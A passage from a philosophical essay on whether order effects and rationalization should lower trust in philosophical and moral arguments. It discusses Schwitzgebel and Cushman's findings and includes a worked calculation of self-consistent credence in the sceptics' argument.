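None of this proves a motive, since someone who already found the conclusion likely, but had no wish for it to be true, might read the evidence the same way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also showed signs of fair dealing when they reported the failed replication themselves and said they were surprised that expertise brought no benefit. Other researchers can check the order effects, though not the broader claim about what those effects mean for philosophy.

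If philosophical reasoning is as unreliable as the sceptics suggest, their own argument loses some of its force, but not all of it. Suppose a reader thinks that philosophical arguments reach the right conclusion 50 per cent of the time if the sceptics are right, and 90 per cent of the time if they are wrong. She should trust the sceptics' argument as much as any other philosophical argument. If she trusted it completely, her trust in all such arguments, including this one, would fall to 50 per cent, which would give her a reason to raise it again. Her trust is consistent only at about 64 per cent, because a 64 per cent chance that the sceptics are right and a 36 per cent chance that they are wrong give an average reliability of about 64 per cent. She ends up less confident in philosophical arguments than she was, but more confident than if she had accepted the sceptics' argument completely.

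If people's tendency to rationalize is a reason to trust moral arguments less, it applies to a person's own arguments as much as to her opponents'. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that people who are quick to accuse others of rationalizing may be doing it themselves, since the accusation gives them a convenient reason to ignore what the others say.
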